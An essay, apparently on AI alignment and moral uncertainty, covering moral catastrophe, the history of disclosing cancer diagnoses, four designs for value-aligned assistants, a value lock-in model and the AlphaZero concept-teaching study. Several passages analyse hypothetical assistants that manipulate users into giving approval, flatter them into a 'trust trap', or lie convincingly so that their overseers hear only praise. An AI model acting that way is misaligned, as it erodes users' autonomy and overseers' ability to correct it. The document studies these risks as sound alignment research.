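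Evan Williams argues partly by induction. Nearly every society he can think of practised slavery, torture, conquest or systematic discrimination, and many of the people responsible seem to have believed sincerely in what they did. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and owned slaves. Williams thinks it would be naive to suppose that ours is the first generation without such a blind spot. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) adds that people who are unsure whether to eat meat or how much to give to charity can hardly claim to know everything morality demands.

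Evan Williams admits that his history is only an impression. His evidence is also odd because he counts past mistakes by present standards, while arguing that present standards are probably mistaken too. A commenter on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a blog post defending Williams's argument, similarly objects that people in a hundred years may condemn us but no reference frame is the true one. A weaker form of the induction still holds. If there are moral facts, and societies have contradicted one another about slavery, war and the treatment of women, then many of them were badly wrong, whichever side was right.

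He also has an argument from numbers. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident about each of fifteen separate practices that it isn't a moral catastrophe. If these judgements are independent, the chance that she is right about all of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so she should think it more likely than not that at least one practice is catastrophic. With thirty practices, her chance of being right about them all falls to about 21 per cent.

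The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The chance of a catastrophe would be 15 × 5 = 75 per cent if at most one of the fifteen practices could be catastrophic, but only 5 per cent if a single possible error in her outlook determined whether she was wrong about all fifteen or none. Evan Williams thinks the true figure is higher than his calculation suggests, because the list should be longer and some of the possible errors exclude each other. For example, courts can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But people's moral mistakes probably tend to occur together, which lowers the figure. The argument gives reason to treat a catastrophe as a serious possibility, but it doesn't establish how probable one is.

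This is the closest any of these writers comes to a prediction, and it leaves out what the wrong is. Evan Williams tries to give an example that his readers will never have considered. He suggests that each human brain may contain two minds, one in each hemisphere, and that the dominant mind gives the orders. In that case, the United States would have some 300 million slaves whom nobody has noticed. Anyone who knows what a slave is can understand this startling idea, but nobody could give an example of a wrong that people lack the concepts to state.

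His advice suits this kind of ignorance. He recommends that people speed up moral and scientific inquiry, save money for the cost of reform, and keep their laws easy to change. Caution alone can't prevent every possible catastrophe, since many issues allow disastrous mistakes in opposite directions. He cites an amendment to the American constitution that Congress passed in 1861, which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery if the states had ratified it. He argues that even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong. He is less convincing when he suggests that faster progress might justify less privacy, or less medical care for the old and dying, though he concedes that such measures might need reversing one day.

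### New kinds of good

In *The Unimagined Good*, Michael Nielsen (2026) asks where new moral ideas come from. He thinks moral discussion focuses too much on choosing among known ways of doing good, when people can also add new ones. He calls the most basic additions "moral primitives", new ideas on which others can build. One of his examples is "turn the other cheek". He argues that before someone thought of it, injured people couldn't imagine responding that way, so they weren't declining to do it.

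A more recent example is giving a kidney to a stranger. Surgeons considered this in the 1950s, but a 1971 psychiatric paper reported that people found the idea "impulsive, suspect, and repugnant". In 1998 Joyce Roush, an American nurse who asked bereaved families about organ donation, heard a surgeon describe an easier operation and offered him one of her kidneys for anyone who needed it. A thirteen-year-old boy received it the next year, and more than fifty people then called the hospital to volunteer.

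Zell Kravinsky, a wealthy businessman, donated a kidney in 2003 after reading that about 1 donor in 4,000 dies. He reasoned that anyone who withholds a kidney from a person who would otherwise die values his own life at 4,000 times the other person's. The ratio is smaller if the patient might have lived on dialysis or found another donor. Kravinsky's wife was furious. Nielsen has not donated a kidney, and he isn't sure whether his medical reasons are excuses.

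Nielsen draws some rules of thumb from such cases, though he doesn't think there is a method for finding new moral ideas. He suggests spending a long time close to a moral problem, looking for cases that seem strange, and paying attention to new technology. He also points out that people invent evils in the same way, and that a new kind of crime is easier to repeat once somebody has committed it.

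He based his rules on ideas he already knew about, and they can guide a search for new ones but not predict what it will find. The ideas he started from were also much easier to understand than to think of. Someone in 1900 who had never heard of transplants would have needed only a short explanation to understand what Roush was doing, because they already knew about gifts, strangers and risk. Much of future morality may be just as easy to explain, and unknown today only because nobody has thought of it yet.

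Even people who had heard the right moral idea might not have guessed that it would become widely accepted. In 379 Gregory, the bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, preached the earliest surviving unequivocal condemnation of slavery. He argued that nobody has the authority to buy or sell human beings, because they are made in God's image. His congregation already knew the concepts he used, and there is no sign that they failed to understand him. Yet almost everyone ignored the argument, and Nielsen estimates that more than 1,200 years passed before others rediscovered the idea and slowly began to act on it.

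## 2004 to 2026: what to align AI with when future values cannot be stated

American doctors reversed one of their moral norms in less than twenty years. In 1961 Donald Oken surveyed physicians in Chicago, and 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues put the same questions to the medical staff of a university hospital, and 97 per cent of those who answered preferred to tell. Only 264 of the 699 staff answered, but even if all the others had preferred not to tell, about 37 per cent would have favoured telling, nearly four times the share in 1961.

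It is unclear why doctors changed their minds. In both surveys they said that clinical experience had shaped their policy most, though the policies were opposite. *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?* calls the causes notoriously hard to identify. The oncology website CancerNetwork describes an older model in which whatever was medically good was good for the patient. Later doctors distinguished the two and took the patient's own beliefs and goals into account.

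People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have to plan for changes like this one. Suppose that someone in 1961 could have built a medical assistant as capable as today's AI systems, to advise hospitals for decades. Its builders could have chosen among four designs:

1. A fixed assistant always follows the values that doctors held in 1961.
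2. An extrapolating assistant works out what people in 1961 would have wanted if they had been wiser and better informed, and follows that.
3. An updated assistant follows current opinion, which its builders measure every few years.
4. A revisable assistant follows rules that later people can examine and replace, along with the concepts the rules use.

### Values fixed in 1961

The fixed assistant would still be hiding cancer diagnoses from patients today, but it would be hard to corrupt. If its rules forbade killing one patient to save five others with the organs, no later fashion or clever argument could make it do so.

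Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a fixed description of human values is not enough to keep an AI system aligned as it gains abilities and meets new situations. He applies this to both written principles and numerical scores that a system tries to maximize. He starts from Hume's point that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. A doctor who kept quiet in 1961 may have acted from conviction, habit or fear of his colleagues, and a record of his choices would look the same in each case.

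Spizzirri also uses Berlin's view that nobody can rank all values on a single scale. Many AI methods assume a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, so that a higher number means a better outcome. Suppose that telling a patient bluntly is neither better nor worse than concealing the truth, and that the two aren't equal. Telling her gently is better than telling her bluntly, but still not better than concealing. No set of numbers can represent this:

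1. If concealing scores at least as high as telling gently, it scores higher than telling bluntly, and so counts as better.
2. If concealing scores lower than telling gently, then telling gently counts as better than concealing.

A program could instead keep a list of options that nothing else beats. Spizzirri replies that it must eventually pick one, either by using a hidden ranking, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time. This objection seems less damaging than he suggests. The woman choosing between law and music also had to pick, and if neither career was better, she couldn't have picked wrongly. An assistant that always picked concealment would be different, because it would be setting a policy for thousands of patients, who might reasonably want a say in it.

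His third, more worrying argument is that an AI system may change the world so much that the words in its instructions no longer draw the distinctions people need. He imagines an assistant whose builders tell it to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. Over time it wins users' trust, partly because trusting users are easier to help, and they approve things they would otherwise have refused. People now need to distinguish manipulated approval from approval that wasn't manipulated. The builders left this distinction out because they had never needed it, much as Carmita Wood's employers had no rule against sexual harassment.

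### Values extrapolated from 1961

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a way to avoid making present values permanent. A powerful AI system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where these improved wishes agreed. In a simple case, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help gives him box B.

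This design could have helped cancer patients well before 1979. If doctors concealed the truth only because they overestimated how much it would hurt people, an assistant that corrected the mistake would have started telling patients at once. But better information might not have been enough. If 1 patient in 50 really did die sooner after hearing the diagnosis, a doctor who cared only about medical benefit could know this and still conceal the truth, while a doctor today would probably tell any patient who wanted to know.

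The result also depends on how the assistant improves people. It could imagine the doctors of 1961 after they had read every relevant study, after they had lived for a year as patients whose own doctors lied to them, or after they had argued with lawyers until they agreed. Each of these might produce a different policy. Joe Carlsmith similarly argued in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that different ways of idealizing the same person may lead to different values, and that there may be nothing about her that settles which one to trust, so at some point she may have to choose what to care about.

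Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that any account of what counts as "full information" in proposals of this kind relies on a view of what makes a human life go well, which people's preferences can't supply. This seems right, and it means the builders' choice of method would bring their own values into the extrapolation.

Yudkowsky used "distance" to describe how hard it might be to explain an improved wish to the person who supposedly has it. She would agree with a short-distance wish as soon as someone explained it, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. A doctor in 1961 could have understood a policy of telling patients, because many of his own patients wanted to be told. The physician of Salerno would have had more trouble understanding a patient's right to refuse. If a machine had extrapolated that right from his values and tried to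 enforce it, he could not have told whether the machine had succeeded or malfunctioned.

### Values updated with opinion

The updated assistant doesn't depend on such speculation. It would have concealed the diagnosis in 1961 and revealed it by 1979. Developers of language models already do something similar. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train the model to give the kind those people prefer, and later repeat the process with new comparisons.

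People building an AI assistant in 1961 would first have had to decide whose opinion it should follow. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* reports that in surveys of the American public from 1948, 1955 and 1962, between 60 and 64 per cent clearly said that doctors should tell patients they have cancer. An assistant that followed the public would have told patients their diagnosis, while one that followed doctors would have lied to them.

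A single rule based on the average opinion can also suit nobody, because it ignores how people differ. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) found that Korean Americans and Mexican Americans were more likely than African Americans and European Americans to want the family to make medical decisions. It recommends that doctors ask each patient whether she wants to receive the information and make the decisions herself or leave both to her family.

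Spizzirri objects that regular updating only replaces one fixed set of values with a newer one. Novack and colleagues could measure the reversal with Oken's questionnaire because the question had stayed the same. But such a survey can't reveal a concern that its designers never thought to ask about. If the physicians of Salerno had polled one another every ten years about when to promise a cure, they might have recorded a steady decline in lying without ever asking whether a patient could refuse treatment.

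### A model of value lock-in

The assistant might also influence the opinions it is supposed to follow. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how this could lead to value lock-in. They treat a person's values as a point *V* in a space with many dimensions. Her AI assistant has an estimate of her values, *M*, based on her past behaviour. *E* is the set of values that would serve her best in the society around her, and it moves as society changes. In the simplest version, at each step

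change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her, *w* is how quickly she learns from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. If *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, she ends up trailing behind it by a distance of

(1 + α/λ) × v/w

Without the assistant, α is zero and she trails by *v*/*w*. If the assistant pulls on her as fast as it learns about her, so that α equals λ, the lag doubles. If it pulls five times as fast as it learns, the lag is six times *v*/*w*.

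She might not notice, because the assistant seems to understand her as well as ever. The distance between her values and its estimate of them settles at *v*/λ, however hard the assistant pulls, so she keeps using it while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and add that flattery from the assistant makes it harder to escape.

They also consider institutions that follow public opinion, so that people who fall behind slow society down. If institutions responded to opinion as quickly as people learn from experience, society would change at half the speed that outside pressures, such as new technology, would otherwise produce. If everyone also had an assistant with α equal to λ, the fraction would fall to a third.

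In the simplest version of the model, a person always catches up eventually if *E* stops moving. The model therefore describes a long delay rather than permanent lock-in, though a delay of decades would matter a great deal to cancer patients.

Its main assumption is that assistants pull people back towards their past values. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models changed people's minds. In one, short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent for at least two months. That is good evidence that AI systems can influence people, but in this case they moved people away from their earlier beliefs. An assistant that argued for telling patients the truth might have made doctors change sooner.

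The model also assumes that at every moment some set of values fits best, meaning that it is the most rewarding under present conditions. In a society that ran on slavery, *E* might well include accepting slavery, and an abolitionist would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claims, and that resisting society may sometimes be a moral duty.

They suggest that an assistant should pull less strongly on a user whose values are far from *E*, and update its picture of her faster. This works in their simulations, but the simulated assistant has access to *E*. In 1961 no assistant could have measured how far a doctor's values were from the best ones unless somebody had already settled whether doctors should tell patients the truth.

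### Recording the reasons

An updated assistant might do better if it knew why people held their opinions. Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences show only that someone ranks one thing above another. In a record of preferences, an addict's craving and a parent's love can look alike, and the abolition of slavery looks like a change of taste. Written principles leave more room for reasons, but nothing in free text distinguishes a value from a slogan.

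They propose "thick models of value", named after thick concepts. Such a model would record how a person's values support one another, for example that she values honesty *because* it makes trust possible. It would also separate changes in her values that she would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. If a user asks for help with her health, an assistant with such a model might find out that she means vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

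In 1961, recording "conceal the diagnosis, because the truth shortens lives" would have been much more useful than recording only "conceal the diagnosis". Anyone who later found that the truth did not shorten lives would have known which rule to reconsider. But people may not know their own reasons. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors in both periods were acting on "emotion-laden personal conviction", although the doctors cited experience. A thick model based on the doctors' stated reasons would have recorded experience as the reason for both policies.

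Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Even a good one could contain only reasons that someone could state. It would help later people see what the doctors of 1961 were trying to protect, but not what those doctors had overlooked.

### Values that later people can revise

Williams's advice to leave future people the means of free inquiry, instead of our own values, suggests the fourth design. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has proposed systems that are uncertain what people want and therefore let people correct them. Spizzirri thinks this is an improvement, but objects that it still rests on the assumption that people's values have the form of a utility function. He wants systems that can also revise the concepts they use to represent values. He leaves open whether anyone can build such a system, and one that could revise its concept of "harm" might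 replace it with a worse one.

A simpler version leaves the rethinking to people. The revisable assistant would follow the hospital's rules, record what it told each patient and what happened afterwards, and let a committee rewrite any rule. Nobody in 1961 would need to foresee what the committee would decide in 1979. The committee could also add a rule about something that had no name in 1961.

Until the committee acted, the assistant would keep lying to patients, and this would make reform less likely. A woman who believes she has an ulcer cannot complain that her doctor hid her cancer. If the assistant lied convincingly, the committee would hear mostly from grateful patients and doctors who thought the policy was working.

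To leave people free to revise a norm, the builders would therefore have to impose at least the norms that make revision possible. They could, for example, require the assistant to publish its rules, open its records after a patient's death, and let independent researchers interview families. These requirements favour openness over secrecy, and many doctors in 1961 would have opposed them.

Later people could also use their freedom badly. They might decide that old patients didn't deserve treatment, or abolish the committee. The builders could guard against this by fixing a few prohibitions and the procedure for changing everything else. They would then be relying on the fixed design for those few rules, and might choose them wrongly. This approach still seems the most sensible of the four, because it doesn't require anyone to state future norms in advance.

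### Whether later people will converge

Freedom to revise is more attractive if people who think for long enough tend to reach the right values. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, examines whether most people with power would arrive at an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. They would have to want whatever is in fact best, so someone who only wanted to help the poor, and would carry on after learning that something else mattered more, wouldn't qualify.

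There is a reasonable case for optimism. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their disagreements are really about facts. Views about slavery, democracy and the treatment of women have improved in many places over the past few centuries. Advanced AI could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, and might be better at ethics than any human. Bostrom once compared the best human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are barely able to do philosophy.

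Forethought thinks present agreement is a poor guide to future agreement. Health is useful for almost any aim, so people with different aims all want it. Once everyone is healthy and rich, those who value pleasure and those who value getting what one wants may pursue very different lives. People may also agree because they have reasons to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation.

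Forethought also compares moral reflection to walking. Suppose two people start at the same place and walk in directions 5 degrees apart. After 10 metres they are less than a metre apart, but after 100 miles they are almost 9 miles apart. People may agree about morality only because they have done little moral reflection so far.

The comparison assumes that the walkers have no common destination. Two people who start on opposite sides of a valley will get closer together if both are climbing towards the same peak. Similarly, mathematicians in different countries reach the same theorems however long they work. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether ethics is like this, so the comparison can't settle the question.

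Past moral progress doesn't settle the question either, because people who grew up with modern values naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction. Forethought adds that some things have got worse, such as factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and killed more than 70 billion land animals in 2025. Many past reforms also depended on victims who could protest, which farmed animals cannot do.

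Attitudes to disclosure give some support to each side. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a 2026 study from an Islamic cultural context, found that 90.5 per cent of participants wanted doctors to tell patients their cancer diagnosis, close to the American figure of 1979. But only 36.3 per cent of the patients, and 6.7 per cent of the health workers, favoured telling patients that their outlook was poor. So people who agree that doctors should tell patients the truth may still disagree about how much to tell them.

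Forethought concludes that the most likely route to a very good future is partial agreement, then trade and compromise between groups that still disagree. William MacAskill had written in *What We Owe the Future* that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Arguments like these first raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and later lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. The figures are guesses, but they show how much a careful person's view can depend on whether people will come to agree or will bargain.

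### Concepts that only machines have

The people of the future may also share their world with machines whose concepts differ from their own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss this possibility in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, produce their answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if it affects what a network does but humans are fundamentally unable to understand it. A concept that people can learn from a good explanation isn't alien in this sense.

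They conjecture that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that matter. They offer no argument for this and leave it to others to prove or refute. Interpretability researchers have a practical reason to hope it is true, since otherwise much of what they want to explain would have no explanation a person could follow.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, take the opposite possibility more seriously. They call a distinction a "xeno-representation" if a language model uses it and people have no adequate concept for it. They first count the distinctions a network could make. A network with ten on/off units has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to pick out a group of those states. That number has 309 digits, so there are far more groups than anyone could describe. But most of the groups are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues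 accept that the count doesn't establish which of them a trained model uses.

A better argument is that the usual research method could miss patterns that match no human concept, even after years of work. Researchers usually start from a human concept, such as deception, collect examples of it and look for a matching pattern inside the model. A questionnaire about English morals could miss Zande moral concepts in the same way.

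Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking first for patterns that recur and that change the model's behaviour when researchers strengthen or suppress them. Researchers could then study a pattern in detail before knowing what it means. In one invented example, the same pattern responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" roughly describes all four, but the model's distinction might be more precise.

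A person could probably learn this concept from enough examples, much as an outsider learns what villagers call honourable. Many xeno-representations may therefore be concepts that people merely lack, as the physician of 1200 lacked the concept of informed consent, rather than alien concepts in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. But until people learn such concepts, safety researchers, who test AI systems for deception, manipulation and the pursuit of power, could miss a danger that fits none of these categories.

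### Teaching grandmasters

Chess provides some evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts inside the program, although it was trained on no human games. Machines and people may come to share concepts simply because they work on the same problems.

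Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected, and searched for patterns of internal activity that were stronger in the chosen lines. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve, a test that removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Finally, they discarded patterns that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

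Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and afterwards tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster in Schut and colleagues | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
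|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness in front of the enemy king, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had originally wanted. The weakness allowed White to give up the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. The same grandmaster described an idea in another puzzle on that concept as useful but "not natural".

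Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may partly have learned to expect strange moves, though players of their strength look for strange moves anyway. The researchers tested only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so the results provide little evidence about the ones they discarded. The experiment is still encouraging because people learned from a machine something that neither they nor the researchers could easily put into words.

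Moral concepts would be harder to teach this way because they have no agreed test of success. A grandmaster who doubts AlphaZero's move can play it out and see who wins. The researchers also found the concepts by using AlphaZero's scores for each position, and nobody has such a score for honour or for whatever moral concept a machine might develop.

A similar experiment could still show whether people can *learn* such a concept. Researchers could show volunteers a hundred of the machine's verdicts and ask them to predict the next twenty. Accurate predictions would not show that the verdicts were right. In 1961, anyone who learned a doctor's rule for which patients to lie to could have predicted his choices, even if the rule was wrong.

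### Harms to AI systems

People might also harm a machine without noticing because they lack the concept for that harm. Nobody knows whether any present AI system can suffer or have interests of its own. If one can, some of the harms might have no human counterpart, since developers can copy a system, delete it or change its values mid-task. Dasgupta's question about whether deleting a copied system counts as killing is already hard, even though it concerns a harm that people can describe.

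People might look in AI systems for signs of harm like Carmita Wood's avoidance of the lift, such as an internal pattern that a system consistently acts to end. That alone would be weak evidence, because a thermostat also turns on the heating whenever a room gets cold. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern affected many unrelated tasks and the system gave up other goals to avoid it.

Developers could easily destroy this evidence without meaning to. Forethought points out that people could design digital minds that never complain about servitude, and even enjoy it, although the servitude might still be bad. A company that trained its systems to be cheerful would be like the hospital in 1961, whose patients had no complaints because nobody had told them what was wrong. The company could at least keep copies of its systems from before that training, so that people with better concepts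 could examine them later.
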